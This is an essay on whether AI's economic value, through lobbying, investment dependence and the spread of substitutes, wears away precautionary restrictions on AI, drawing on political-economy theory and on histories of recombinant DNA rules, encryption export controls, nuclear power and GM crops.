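# Whether AI's economic value wears away precautionary restrictions on it

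## The claim that AI restrictions wear away, and why it matters

A precautionary restriction is a limit that a government, a company or a profession puts on building or using a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. Proposals for such restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) became prominent in 2023, when thousands of scientists and businesspeople signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Other proposals would require developers to be licensed, cap the computing power used to train a single model, or bind states by treaty to halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

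People who agree that AI might be dangerous disagree about what would happen to such limits once they were in force. Some expect governments to loosen them whether or not the danger has passed, because AI is worth so much to the firms that sell it, the people who use it and the armies that want it. Others fear that the limits would remain after the reasons for them were gone. They point to nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops, which governments held back for decades even though they too were valuable.

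### The argument in steps

The case for early failure has no canonical statement, but its supporters rely on something like this:

1. The payoffs from advanced AI are very large.
2. Many people, firms and states share in those payoffs, or expect to.
3. Everyone who expects to gain has a reason to press for looser rules, or to get round the rules that exist.
4. This pressure is stronger than whatever keeps rules in place.
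5. So a restriction on AI is likelier to lose its force too early than to survive too long.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, make nearly the whole argument in this sequence. They review the arguments over whether AI could make the world economy grow many times faster than it ever has, and consider regulation as one obstacle. They argue that AI that can widely replace human labour might raise output by several factors of ten, which would create "powerful incentives for eliminating or bypassing any existing constraints". Their conclusion is weaker than step 5, though. They think regulation is unlikely to hold growth to historical rates for several decades, but concede that they cannot rule it out. A rule that lasted twenty years and then collapsed would fit their forecast. They also admit that history offers little guidance, since few if any past technologies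 could have raised output tenfold.

Dario Amodei is more pessimistic in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and has lobbied for some AI rules, mostly without success in the United States. He blames the money at stake, "literally trillions of dollars per year", for the difficulty that even the simplest measures have had, and calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation may struggle to restrain it at all. This is evidence about adopting rules rather than keeping them. Once a rule is in force, its opponents are the ones who must get the law changed, and a lobby strong enough to block a bill may not be strong enough to repeal a law.

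The boldest version of this claim comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job. *The future of AI is already written* compares civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. It argues that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if the technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. The essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs, so the founders have something to gain if readers think resistance is pointless. Luke Drago's reply, *Technocalvinism* (October 2025), rejects this determinism and argues that societies can still choose which technologies to advance first.

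Most of the disagreement comes down to step 4. The first three steps were true, to some degree, of nuclear power as well.

### Erosion and lock-in

Erosion is the loss of a restriction's force. The plainest form is repeal. A Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation notes that Donald Trump's administration rescinded its predecessor's AI safety requirements. The same paper gives an example of dilution, in which the rule was weakened before it existed. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which frontier developers may choose to share their models with federal evaluators, after he withdrew a more ambitious draft for fear that it would get in the way of American leadership. Delay leaves a rule on the books but moves its date, as the German parliament did in 2010 when it extended the working lives of nuclear plants that an earlier law had marked for closure.

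The remaining two forms, weak enforcement and technical change, can leave the text of a rule untouched. Erdil and Besiroglu recount an example of weak enforcement. Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery, but smugglers carried out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, until the government gave up and repealed the bans. Because the bans were meant to protect British industry and not safety, the episode is better evidence about policing a valuable technology than about what happens to precautionary rules. Technical change can weaken a compute threshold, which is a legal limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). If programmers learn to get the same ability out of less calculation, a model that the legislature meant to catch falls below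 the limit.

Lock-in occurs when a restriction survives after the reasons for it have gone, or after evidence has shown them to be weak. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan, fears it enough to oppose most early regulation. In the interview *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, he worries that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". In a 2026 paper on the best time to launch superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns of a pause that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He compares those in charge of a pause to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water, then balks again a minute later. They might likewise say "not today" each time the launch date came round. Bostrom thinks that competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries more about a world in which one dominant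 state or international body decides for everybody.

To judge whether a restriction was removed too early or kept too long, we need a view about the risk, not just a record of how long the restriction lasted. In 1974 biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and they soon resumed most of them under agreed guidelines. The moratorium was short, but it had served its purpose. Similarly, a rule that lasts fifty years because the danger lasts that long is not an example of lock-in.

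### What depends on the answer

Nobody yet knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, so a government that writes rules now has to consider both that it may be easy and that it may be hard.

| | AI proves easy to make safe | AI proves hard to make safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rules erode early | Society loses a few years of benefits | Protection lapses while the danger remains |
| Rules lock in | Society loses decades of benefits | Protection holds |

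If excessive rules on AI wear away, a government can err on the side of caution without doing much lasting harm, because firms and users will get the rules removed when the danger turns out to be small. This idea appeals to people who favor restrictions because it gives them an answer to the complaint that regulation will hold AI back as it did nuclear power.

The right-hand column is the problem, because the pressure in step 3 comes from what AI is worth, and a system can earn its owner a great deal of money while its successors are becoming dangerous. That pressure will therefore remove necessary rules along with needless ones, unless evidence of danger creates enough opposing pressure to protect the necessary ones. Anyone who relies on erosion to limit the downsides of caution has to explain why caution would still work when it was needed. Bostrom adds another risk, which is that a pause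 that comes too early looks pointless and makes people less willing to pause later, when it would have helped.

How much erosion matters depends on how long a restriction has to hold. In the 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith starts from the premise that safety research takes time and fails if it doesn't get enough at each stage of development. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that an international halt could last for decades: too many actors could build AI, a new government might pull its country out, and states cannot easily check one another's research on algorithms. Carlsmith thinks a halt of a few years looks feasible with a large enough coalition, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety work anyway. On this view, erosion would be tolerable in the second decade but not in the first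 two years.

### Nuclear power and GM crops

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, has licensed American nuclear reactors since 1975. Building a new one is still legal, but AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes how the commission tightened its demands until new plants no longer made economic sense. Rules that permit an activity on paper but make it too costly or slow in practice amount to a de facto ban. Dozens of reactors already on order opened in the 1970s and 1980s, and American capacity went flat only around 1990, so the blogger Scott Alexander exaggerates when he writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) that the commission prevented any plant from being built between 1975 and 2023. Regulation was also not the only cause of the industry's decline, since high interest rates and cheap gas hurt it too.

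GM crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, usually so that they resist insects or survive a weedkiller. Farmers began to grow them on a large scale in the 1990s. American farmers took them up quickly and now plant more than 70 million hectares. The European Union stopped approving new varieties for several years around 2000 without passing a formal ban, and European farmers still plant only about 0.1 million hectares. The restriction has held far better for growing the crops than for using them, since European livestock eat a good deal of imported GM soya.

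### Grace: incentives are weaker than they look

Katja Grace wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) for people who feared AI but had dismissed the idea of slowing it down, partly because they thought the economic incentives were irresistible. Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, answers with a list of technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value, but whose research or uptake seems drastically slower than it could be because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, GM foods, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. It also includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Grace finds human genetic engineering especially telling because many countries have barely pursued it, without any explicit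 agreement, although it might make a country more competitive.

Her second piece of evidence is penicillin, which was neglected even though nothing restricted it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. If large payoffs reliably led people to develop technologies, someone should have tried sooner. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought". She suspects that the opposite view comes from a bad habit of treating any force above zero as unlimited, and replies that "things in the real world often come down to actual finite quantities".

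Grace also objects to step 1. She argues that an AI that would probably destroy the world, including its maker, is worth nothing to its maker, so no one has a fundamental economic incentive to build it. She grants that this holds only if the makers understand the danger and would not collect their rewards before the harm occurred.

The list seriously weakens the claim because it shows that great value does not by itself overcome caution, so Step 4 needs a separate argument. But Grace looked for technologies that caution had slowed and did not count the valuable ones where caution gave way, so we cannot use her list to estimate how often restraint lasts. Barnett and colleagues also argue that the examples do not resemble AI, because coal and gas could substitute for nuclear energy and human cloning would take decades to produce benefits.

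### Barnett: a long pause is plausible and very hard to hold

Matthew Barnett, the first author of that 2025 essay, had earlier addressed the opposite fear, that restrictions would last. In a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, Barnett put the chance of long legal restrictions on advanced AI at between 10% and 50%. To count, the restrictions had to delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no regulation, and have no fixed, predictable end date. Barnett defined "advanced" as able to do nearly all human intellectual work for under $25 per hour's worth of thinking.

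Barnett divided past moratoria into those that ended soon and those that became lasting bans. The first group contains the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, a partial American moratorium on genetic screening in 2013, and another in 2014 on gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities. In the second group, the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to the 1963 treaty against above-ground testing, and moratoria on human cloning and heritable gene editing have become law in many countries. These cases are too few to estimate how often moratoria last, and the 1958 case does not fit neatly into the second group, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

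Barnett thought AI could join the second group in any of three ways. Governments might ban it outright from a general fear of it, as they did with cloning. They might declare a temporary pause and then extend it. Germany announced a three-month halt after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, and that halt became part of a complete exit from nuclear power. Or governments might add requirements until nobody could meet them, which is how Barnett reads the history of American reactors. Extending a pause seemed to Barnett the natural default, since no one knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe.

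Yet Barnett also considered such a pause extremely hard to sustain, and compared the problem to that of tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would like to tax capital properly, but havens persist because each one profits by undercutting the rest. A country that broke the pause on AI would gain far more than a tax haven does, and breaking it would get cheaper every year as the price of computing fell. Barnett argued that the world would probably need a global police state to sustain the pause for more than a few decades.

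In an Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander reports that most participants in the debate agreed that a pause would have to be temporary. He was less sure that only a police state could make one last. He points out that people a century ago would have said the same about stopping the construction of houses, yet California has nearly done so with ordinary permits. The analogy is imperfect because a developer can train a model abroad, while a builder can't move a San Francisco house elsewhere to avoid the city's rules.

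The fears of lock-in and of early erosion are compatible, and Barnett held both for a time. They concern different lengths of time and often different places: one country may keep a needless rule for decades while the worldwide limit fails. This difference also explains why estimates seem to conflict. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance that humanity prevents human-level AI indefinitely at between 1% and 10%, well below most of Barnett's range. But Barnett was estimating the chance of a delay of ten years or more, which need not be permanent. A restriction that ends after fifteen years could justify either fear. It was lock-in for the last twelve years if researchers had shown by the third that AI was easy to make safe, and it eroded too soon if they were still looking for a solution when it ended.

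## How economic value turns into pressure to relax a rule

Most people who lose from a regulation never do anything about it, even if everyone who expects to gain from AI has a reason to press for looser rules (step 3 of the argument for early failure). Lost value can change a rule only if the losers notice their loss, enough of them organise, and they then offer politicians something they want, such as votes, money or investment. The result may be a repeal, but firms will often settle for a later deadline, a wider exemption or a lack of inspections.

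### Who notices and who organises

If a government switched off an AI model that millions of people used at work, those users would complain the same day. If it instead forbade developers to train a better model, users would lose only the marginal value, which is what the new model would have added to the ones they still have. Few users would miss that value because they never had it. A patient, for example, can't know that the forbidden model would have found a treatment. Limits on training frontier AI mostly cause invisible losses like this.

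Few households have much money at stake either. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) cites bank data suggesting that only 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month. Many more people use free versions, and the tools may be worth far more to users than they cost, but spending so little gives people little reason to write to Congress.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why even people who notice a loss often fail to act together. Political scientists before him had tended to assume that people would pursue a common interest much as they pursue their own. Olson argued that the repeal of a bad law benefits every member of a group, even those who did nothing to bring it about, so each member does best to let the others do the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider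 Problem* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player gains by not contributing but all end up worse off than if everyone had contributed. Small groups act together more often because a single member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign. Large groups usually need compulsion or a private reward that only members receive.

Suppose a rule on AI costs $300 billion a year, and a $100 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of repealing it by one percentage point. If 300 million users bore the whole cost, each would lose $1,000 a year. As a group they should pay for the campaign, since a 1% chance of saving $300 billion is worth $3 billion. But few would give, because a user who gave $100 would raise the chance of repeal by one in a hundred million and would expect to get back a thousandth of a cent.

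Now suppose that five firms bear a fifth of the cost. Each firm loses $12 billion, and the loss to each user falls to $800. A 1% chance of saving $12 billion is worth $120 million, so any one of the firms would profit from paying for the whole campaign. Together the firms lose only a quarter as much as the users do, yet they would do nearly all the lobbying. If they succeeded, users would also get back $240 billion a year.

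Widely shared benefits create little political pressure to relax a rule unless firms also profit from them or users notice the loss. The pressure depends less on AI's total value than on its capturable value, the part that developers and business customers can keep as profit or advantage. A free model that saved many lives but earned nobody much money might have fewer effective defenders than a profitable advertising system.

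Firms can also help users notice how a restriction would affect them. In 2015, when New York City proposed to cap the number of cars working for ride-hailing companies, Uber added a display to its app that showed customers how long they would wait under the cap. The city dropped the plan within days, but users' anger only delayed the cap, which the city imposed in 2018.

### The people a rule protects

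Olson's logic applies to a rule's defenders as well as its opponents. The political scientist James Q. Wilson considered both groups, most fully in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), by sorting policies according to whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many.

| | A few bear the costs | Many bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **A few get the benefits** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as employers and unions do over labour law | Client politics: a small group wins a favour at everyone else's expense, often unnoticed |
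| **Many get the benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics: an advocate has to rouse the public against an organised opponent | Majoritarian politics: large, loosely organised publics decide, as with state pensions |

A safety rule for frontier AI is a case of what James Q. Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of developers pay for it and everyone else gets a little more protection. Wilson thought that such laws could pass when a skilled advocate, often helped by a scandal or disaster, drew public attention to a problem, as Ralph Nader did with car safety in the 1960s.

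A proposal to relax the same rule is closer to client politics, because the developers gain a lot while the added risk is spread across everyone. An advocate who roused the public to get the law passed has to keep people interested for as long as the danger lasts, but the developers employ lobbyists every year anyway. This is a good reason to expect erosion even if AI is no more valuable than other technologies.

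Some AI rules belong elsewhere in the table. Limits on the use of copyrighted work for training set AI firms against publishers and record companies, which are also experienced at lobbying. Established developers might even welcome a licensing scheme if it kept newcomers out, and they would then defend it after it no longer served its safety purpose.

### Why waste strengthens a rule's opponents

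Some of what a rule's opponents lose goes to somebody else. If a state forbids AI systems to draft wills, lawyers receive part of the money that AI firms lose, so lawyers have a reason to defend the ban. But people who cannot afford a lawyer may go without a will, and nobody gains from that. Economists call this a deadweight loss, meaning that value disappears instead of changing hands.

The economist Gary Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, modelled its political effect. In the simplest version, taxpayers lobby to shrink a subsidy and its recipients lobby to enlarge it:

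nₜF(Rₜ) = I(pₛ, pₜ) = nₛG(Rₛ)

Each of nₜ taxpayers loses Rₜ, and each of nₛ recipients gains Rₛ. The government collects F(Rₜ) from each taxpayer, which is less than Rₜ because people work less or rearrange their affairs to avoid tax. It has to spend G(Rₛ) to make each recipient better off by Rₛ, and G(Rₛ) is more than Rₛ because subsidies distort behaviour too. The total amount transferred, I, rises with the recipients' pressure, pₛ, and falls with the taxpayers' pressure, pₜ.

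If the taxpayers' lobbying cuts the transfer by one dollar, their burden falls by 1/F′ dollars, where F′ is the revenue the government gets from the last dollar of burden. The recipients lose 1/G′ dollars, where G′ is the cost of delivering their last dollar of benefit. Without waste, each side has one dollar at stake. If half of the last dollar taken from taxpayers is wasted, F′ is 0.5 and the taxpayers save $2. If delivering a dollar of benefit costs $1.25, the recipients lose 80 cents. More waste therefore gives the taxpayers a stronger reason to oppose the transfer and the recipients a weaker reason to defend it.

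Becker's model of subsidies can apply to a safety rule, with AI firms and users in place of the taxpayers and the people the rule protects in place of the recipients. If a rule costs $300 billion a year and provides protection worth $60 billion, its opponents have five times as much at stake as its defenders. If the protection is worth $600 billion instead, the defenders have twice as much at stake as the opponents. People who rely on erosion to correct excessive caution need political pressure to remove needless rules and spare necessary ones, and the model offers some hope that it would.

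The hope depends on both sides being about equally good at turning their stakes into pressure, which Becker treated as a separate factor. They probably aren't equally good at it in AI safety. The people whom a rule protects live all over the world, some are not yet born, and none can look up how large their risk is, whereas a firm that stands to lose $12 billion can put that figure in a board paper. So a rule could be relaxed even if its benefits were twice its costs. Becker's equilibrium also describes where the contest settles but not how long that takes, and other economists have explained why wasteful policies often persist.

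### A race between the regulator and the industry

In *Regulating AI* (2025), the Stanford political economist Steven Callander considers a regulator that does not yet know which rules AI needs. Laboratory tests reveal only some of a technology's effects on society, so the regulator has to learn about the rest from its use. But wider use also makes the industry larger and politically stronger. By the time the regulator knows which rules are needed, the industry may be able to block them.

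Market power turns into political power only to the extent that it brings a firm something politicians need. Callander names four such things:

- numbers, meaning how many votes there are among the industry's workers and suppliers;
- a message that the public finds sympathetic;
- money;
- coverage, meaning whether those votes are in places that decide elections.

AI developers are rich but employ few people, so they should have fewer people to mobilize politically than carmakers or farmers with the same revenue. Money can partly make up for this. Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. AI investors have since set up their own campaign funds.

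One of Callander's two remedies is to separate markets from politics. A legislature could give authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry is strong enough to choose its own regulator. In the United States, opponents would then usually need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to change the agency's powers by law. Callander wonders how different finance would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s instead of after. But the bureau was weakened in 2025, when the Trump administration ordered its staff to stop most of their work and Congress nearly halved the ceiling on its funding through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority.

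The other remedy is to structure the industry so that no firm has every source of political power. Regulators might keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most workers and the most popular products, for instance by separating the developers of large models from the makers of apps. Callander hopes that companies in a divided industry would also lobby against each other, and so reveal what they know about the technology's dangers. But a legislature has to pass either remedy while it can still defeat the industry.

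Callander does not test the argument, which is more about a regulator's power to make or tighten rules than about whether existing rules survive. Lobbies find it harder to repeal a law than to block a bill, which favours making rules early, but early rules are also the most likely to be wrong.

### Governments depend on investment

Firms can influence governments without lobbying. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in any market economy. Governments want jobs and growth because voters punish them for recessions, but private firms decide how much to invest. Officials cannot order firms to invest, so they have to offer attractive conditions. In a 1982 essay, *The Market as Prison*, Lindblom described the penalty for failing to do so as automatic. Firms that expect a rule to reduce their profits invest less,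 without any need to coordinate, and the economy weakens.

AI investment is now large enough for this to matter. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. A few companies do much of the investing. Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capital spending planned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 at $720–740 billion. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

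It is harder to say how much American growth depends on this spending, because much of the equipment is imported and imports don't count towards GDP. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, attributes half of the growth in the year to mid-2026 to technology investment on the broadest definition. The share falls to 36% on a narrower definition that subtracts imports, and Knightley settles on about a third. In a similar calculation at the Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) found that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The contribution varies widely between quarters. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that AI-related imports roughly cancelled out AI-related investment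 in the third quarter, when growth reached 4.3%.

These shares exaggerate what the economy would lose without the boom. Some of the workers and money now going into data centres would go elsewhere, and the Federal Reserve would probably set lower interest rates, which would help housebuilding. When Furman ran the Federal Reserve's economic model with and without the extra data-centre spending, GDP was only about 0.3% higher with it. Adding the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom brought the effect to 0.6%. In the model, if the boom and the share-price gains both vanished, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a point in the year after. Furman did not count any gains in productivity from using AI.

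A government could survive a loss of that size, but officials respond to what they believe, and some of what they hear is much more alarming. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who studies the financing of data centres, told Columbia Business School that "we'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers". As Lindblom would expect, Donald Trump has already used the boom as an argument against regulation. Mugglehead, a news site, reports that in November 2025 he credited AI investment with making the American economy the "hottest" in the world, and warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow it.

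Share prices may create more pressure to relax a rule than construction does. A limit on training frontier models would leave firms free to build data centres for the models they already sell, but it could destroy investors' hopes for later ones. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A fall in their share prices would show up in millions of retirement accounts, drawing attention to the rule from people who would never notice a missing model.

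However, dependence on investment does not always prevent regulation. In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), the political scientist David Vogel showed that American business lost many fights over pollution and consumer safety in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the public took prosperity for granted. Firms regained influence after the economy weakened. By Vogel's reasoning, an AI boom that made voters feel rich might make them more willing to accept strict rules, at least while the boom lasted.

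### Recombinant DNA

The history of the American guidelines on recombinant DNA offers a rough test of whether value or evidence loosens a rule. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, replaced scientists' voluntary moratorium with detailed guidelines that prohibited some experiments and required researchers to do others in sealed laboratories or with weakened bacteria. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the start of 1979 and several more times by 1982. By then most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary precautions.

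Evidence about safety came before the main relaxation of the rules. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider the strain of *E. coli* bacteria that most laboratories used. They concluded that researchers were very unlikely to accidentally make it cause an epidemic. NIH also sponsored an experiment in which scientists tried to cause harm by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria. Mice that were fed or injected with the living bacteria did not become infected.

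The technology's commercial value grew over the same years. Genentech, founded in 1976 to exploit recombinant DNA, announced in 1978 that its scientists had made human insulin in bacteria, and it sold shares to the public in 1980. Yet the industry was tiny when Congress considered turning the guidelines into law in 1977. University scientists did most of the lobbying against the bills, none of which passed. They were the kind of group Olson thought could organise, because they were few and each had research at stake.

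Commercial pressure is easiest to see in the limit on batch size. The guidelines at first limited batches of recombinant organisms to ten litres, too little to manufacture a drug. NIH granted companies exceptions one at a time, then loosened the limit for everyone. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that competition had a wider influence. In her account, advocates of relaxing the rules made the Falmouth meeting sound more reassuring than it was, since participants who dismissed the risk of an epidemic still worried about smaller hazards.

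Evidence about the danger grew at the same time as the work's value, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. But the work was already valuable to scientists in 1976, when they accepted strict rules, and their understanding of the danger had changed considerably by 1979. It seems likely that the evidence made relaxation possible and that commercial value made it faster and broader. No known epidemic has come from a recombinant organism since, so the restriction seems to have ended for good reasons, with some help from interested parties.

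### Encryption

New safety evidence played a much smaller part in ending American export controls on encryption, the software that scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Companies could easily export only weak products, typically with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days using idle computers.

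The costs of the controls fell mostly on software firms, whose foreign customers could see they were getting an inferior product. As commerce moved online, banks and retailers joined the software firms in opposing the controls. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. By 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls.

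The Clinton administration gave way on encryption exports in stages. In 1996 it let firms export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 it dropped that condition and allowed stronger encryption for banks and some other users. In January 2000 it let companies sell products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review.

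The FBI and the intelligence agencies still considered strong encryption dangerous, and nobody had shown that it would not harm their work. But the controls had become less useful. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so a foreign criminal could buy one of them instead. A federal appeals panel also ruled that year that the controls violated the free-speech rights of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code. Opponents of the controls had their own safety argument too, since weak encryption exposed ordinary people and companies to theft.

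The controls protected an existing intelligence capability, so they were not purely a precaution against an unproved harm. They are still a warning for AI, which firms can also sell worldwide as software, because the government relaxed them while its own security agencies still thought the danger was real. But the change took years, and economic value was not the only cause. Software firms had been lobbying since the early 1990s, and they got most of what they wanted only after foreign products had made the controls easy to avoid. A restriction that needed to hold for only two or three years, the length of halt that Carlsmith considers most valuable for AI safety, could well have survived pressure of that strength.

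## Whether AI's payoffs differ from those of nuclear power and GM crops

American controls on encryption gave way within ten years, but limits on new reactors in the United States and on GM crops in Europe have lasted for decades. If AI pays off in the same way as reactors and GM crops, restrictions on it could last as long. Anyone who thinks AI will be different has to explain how its payoffs differ, and six features of those payoffs seem likely to matter.

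| | Nuclear power | GM crops | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of benefit** | About $16 billion a year in cheaper US electricity, plus cleaner air | About $19 billion a year for farmers worldwide | About $183 billion a year for US consumers, plus gains to businesses |
| **Speed of return** | About ten years to build the latest US reactors | One season for a farmer, after a decade or more of development | Often less than a year |
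| **Substitutes** | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Ordinary seed and pesticides | Few for AI as a whole, several for any one model |
| **Capturable value** | Small beside the gains to public health | About a quarter of the early gains from GM cotton | Revenue of about $150 billion a year at two developers |
| **Visibility to users** | Low | Low | High for existing models |
| **Use before restriction** | Widespread | Widespread in America, slight in Europe | Widespread for existing models, none for forbidden ones |

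### Size, speed and substitutes

AI's present benefits are not obviously larger than those Americans gave up by building so few reactors. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates what Americans would save if new reactors replaced coal for a fifth of their electricity, under rules that let builders match South Korean costs. Construction makes up about 80% of the cost of nuclear power, and South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price. Matching that price would cut the cost of American nuclear power from $150 per megawatt-hour to about $60, while coal costs at least $70. Heninger settled on a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour, which comes to $16 billion a year, or about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. That is probably too high, because South Korea also keeps costs down by building the same designs repeatedly,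 which has little to do with safety rules.

Cleaner air would have been worth much more than cheaper power. Heninger estimates that replacing that much coal would prevent about 20,000 early deaths and $30 billion of climate damage each year. American agencies typically value preventing a death at around $10 million, so preventing those deaths alone would be worth about $200 billion a year. If the reactors replaced gas instead, they would prevent only about 2,000 deaths and save almost nothing on electricity bills.

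Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 Americans who use AI whether they would give up every AI tool for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who refused at each price, they calculated that the average user in March 2026 would need $124.50 to go without AI for a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the annual figure at $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The survey's offers were hypothetical, so people may have exaggerated, but about 12% refused even $500, and the calculation left out any value above that amount.

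GM crops have the smallest payoff of the three. The agricultural economist Graham Brookes, whose research the biotechnology industry has helped to fund, estimated that they raised farmers' incomes by $18.8 billion worldwide in 2020.

These totals describe today's AI, and economists disagree about how much larger its benefits will become. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, contrasts Brynjolfsson, who expects the technology to create much more wealth, with Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2024 that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". Acemoglu based his estimate on the tasks that models of that time were meant to perform, so it is of little use for judging systems that could do most jobs.

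AI differs more clearly in how quickly it pays off. The newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about ten years to build, and their owners had to borrow throughout. A regulator can ruin such an investment without banning anything. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger considers rule changes during construction especially damaging. An AI developer, by contrast, can train a model and start selling it within a year. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Quick returns give a company money for lobbying and let politicians see the benefits before the next election.

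Nuclear restrictions lasted in good part because utilities had substitutes. Between 2010 and 2022, gas rose from 24% to 40% of American electricity, while coal fell from 45% to 20%. As gas became cheap, utilities had less reason to fight for reactors, and by Heninger's own figures they would now save little by switching to nuclear. European farmers could likewise keep planting ordinary maize. The few who grow GM maize are mostly in Spain, where the insects it resists do the most damage.

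Barnett and colleagues were right to stress this difference, since nothing else offers what advanced AI might. But a ban on one kind of model leaves people with other models, which are much closer substitutes for it than coal is for nuclear power.

### Who keeps the value and who notices it

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue projected over a full year, at about $81 billion. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI was nearing $70 billion on a similar measure in September. Together that is about five times the $30 billion combined run rate that Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) gave for the start of the year in *An update on AI's most important number*. No reactor builder ever had revenue growing at that rate to defend, although the two companies spend much of this money on computing,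 so their profits are far smaller.

AI developers used to keep very little of their products' value. Collis estimated that American consumers received about 93% of the gains from generative AI in 2024, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by the economist William Nordhaus suggesting that innovators usually capture only about 3% of the benefits of major technologies. The developers' share has probably risen since 2024, but it is hard to say by how much because their revenue is worldwide and comes largely from businesses, whereas the surveys cover American consumers.

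GM seed companies also kept a substantial share. José Falck-Zepeda, Greg Traxler and Robert Nelson (2000) estimated how the $240 million in gains from insect-resistant cotton was split in 1996, its first commercial season in America. Farmers gained 59%, while Monsanto and its seed partner took 26%. American consumers received 9%, through slightly lower cotton prices that hardly anyone would have connected with genetic engineering. So the crop had organised defenders in farming states, but shoppers had little reason to care about it.

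Consumers also can't tell a reactor's electricity from a gas plant's, whereas AI users know what they are using. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, over 100 million of whom paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report on an OpenAI press briefing. OpenAI had reported about half as many individual subscribers in February.

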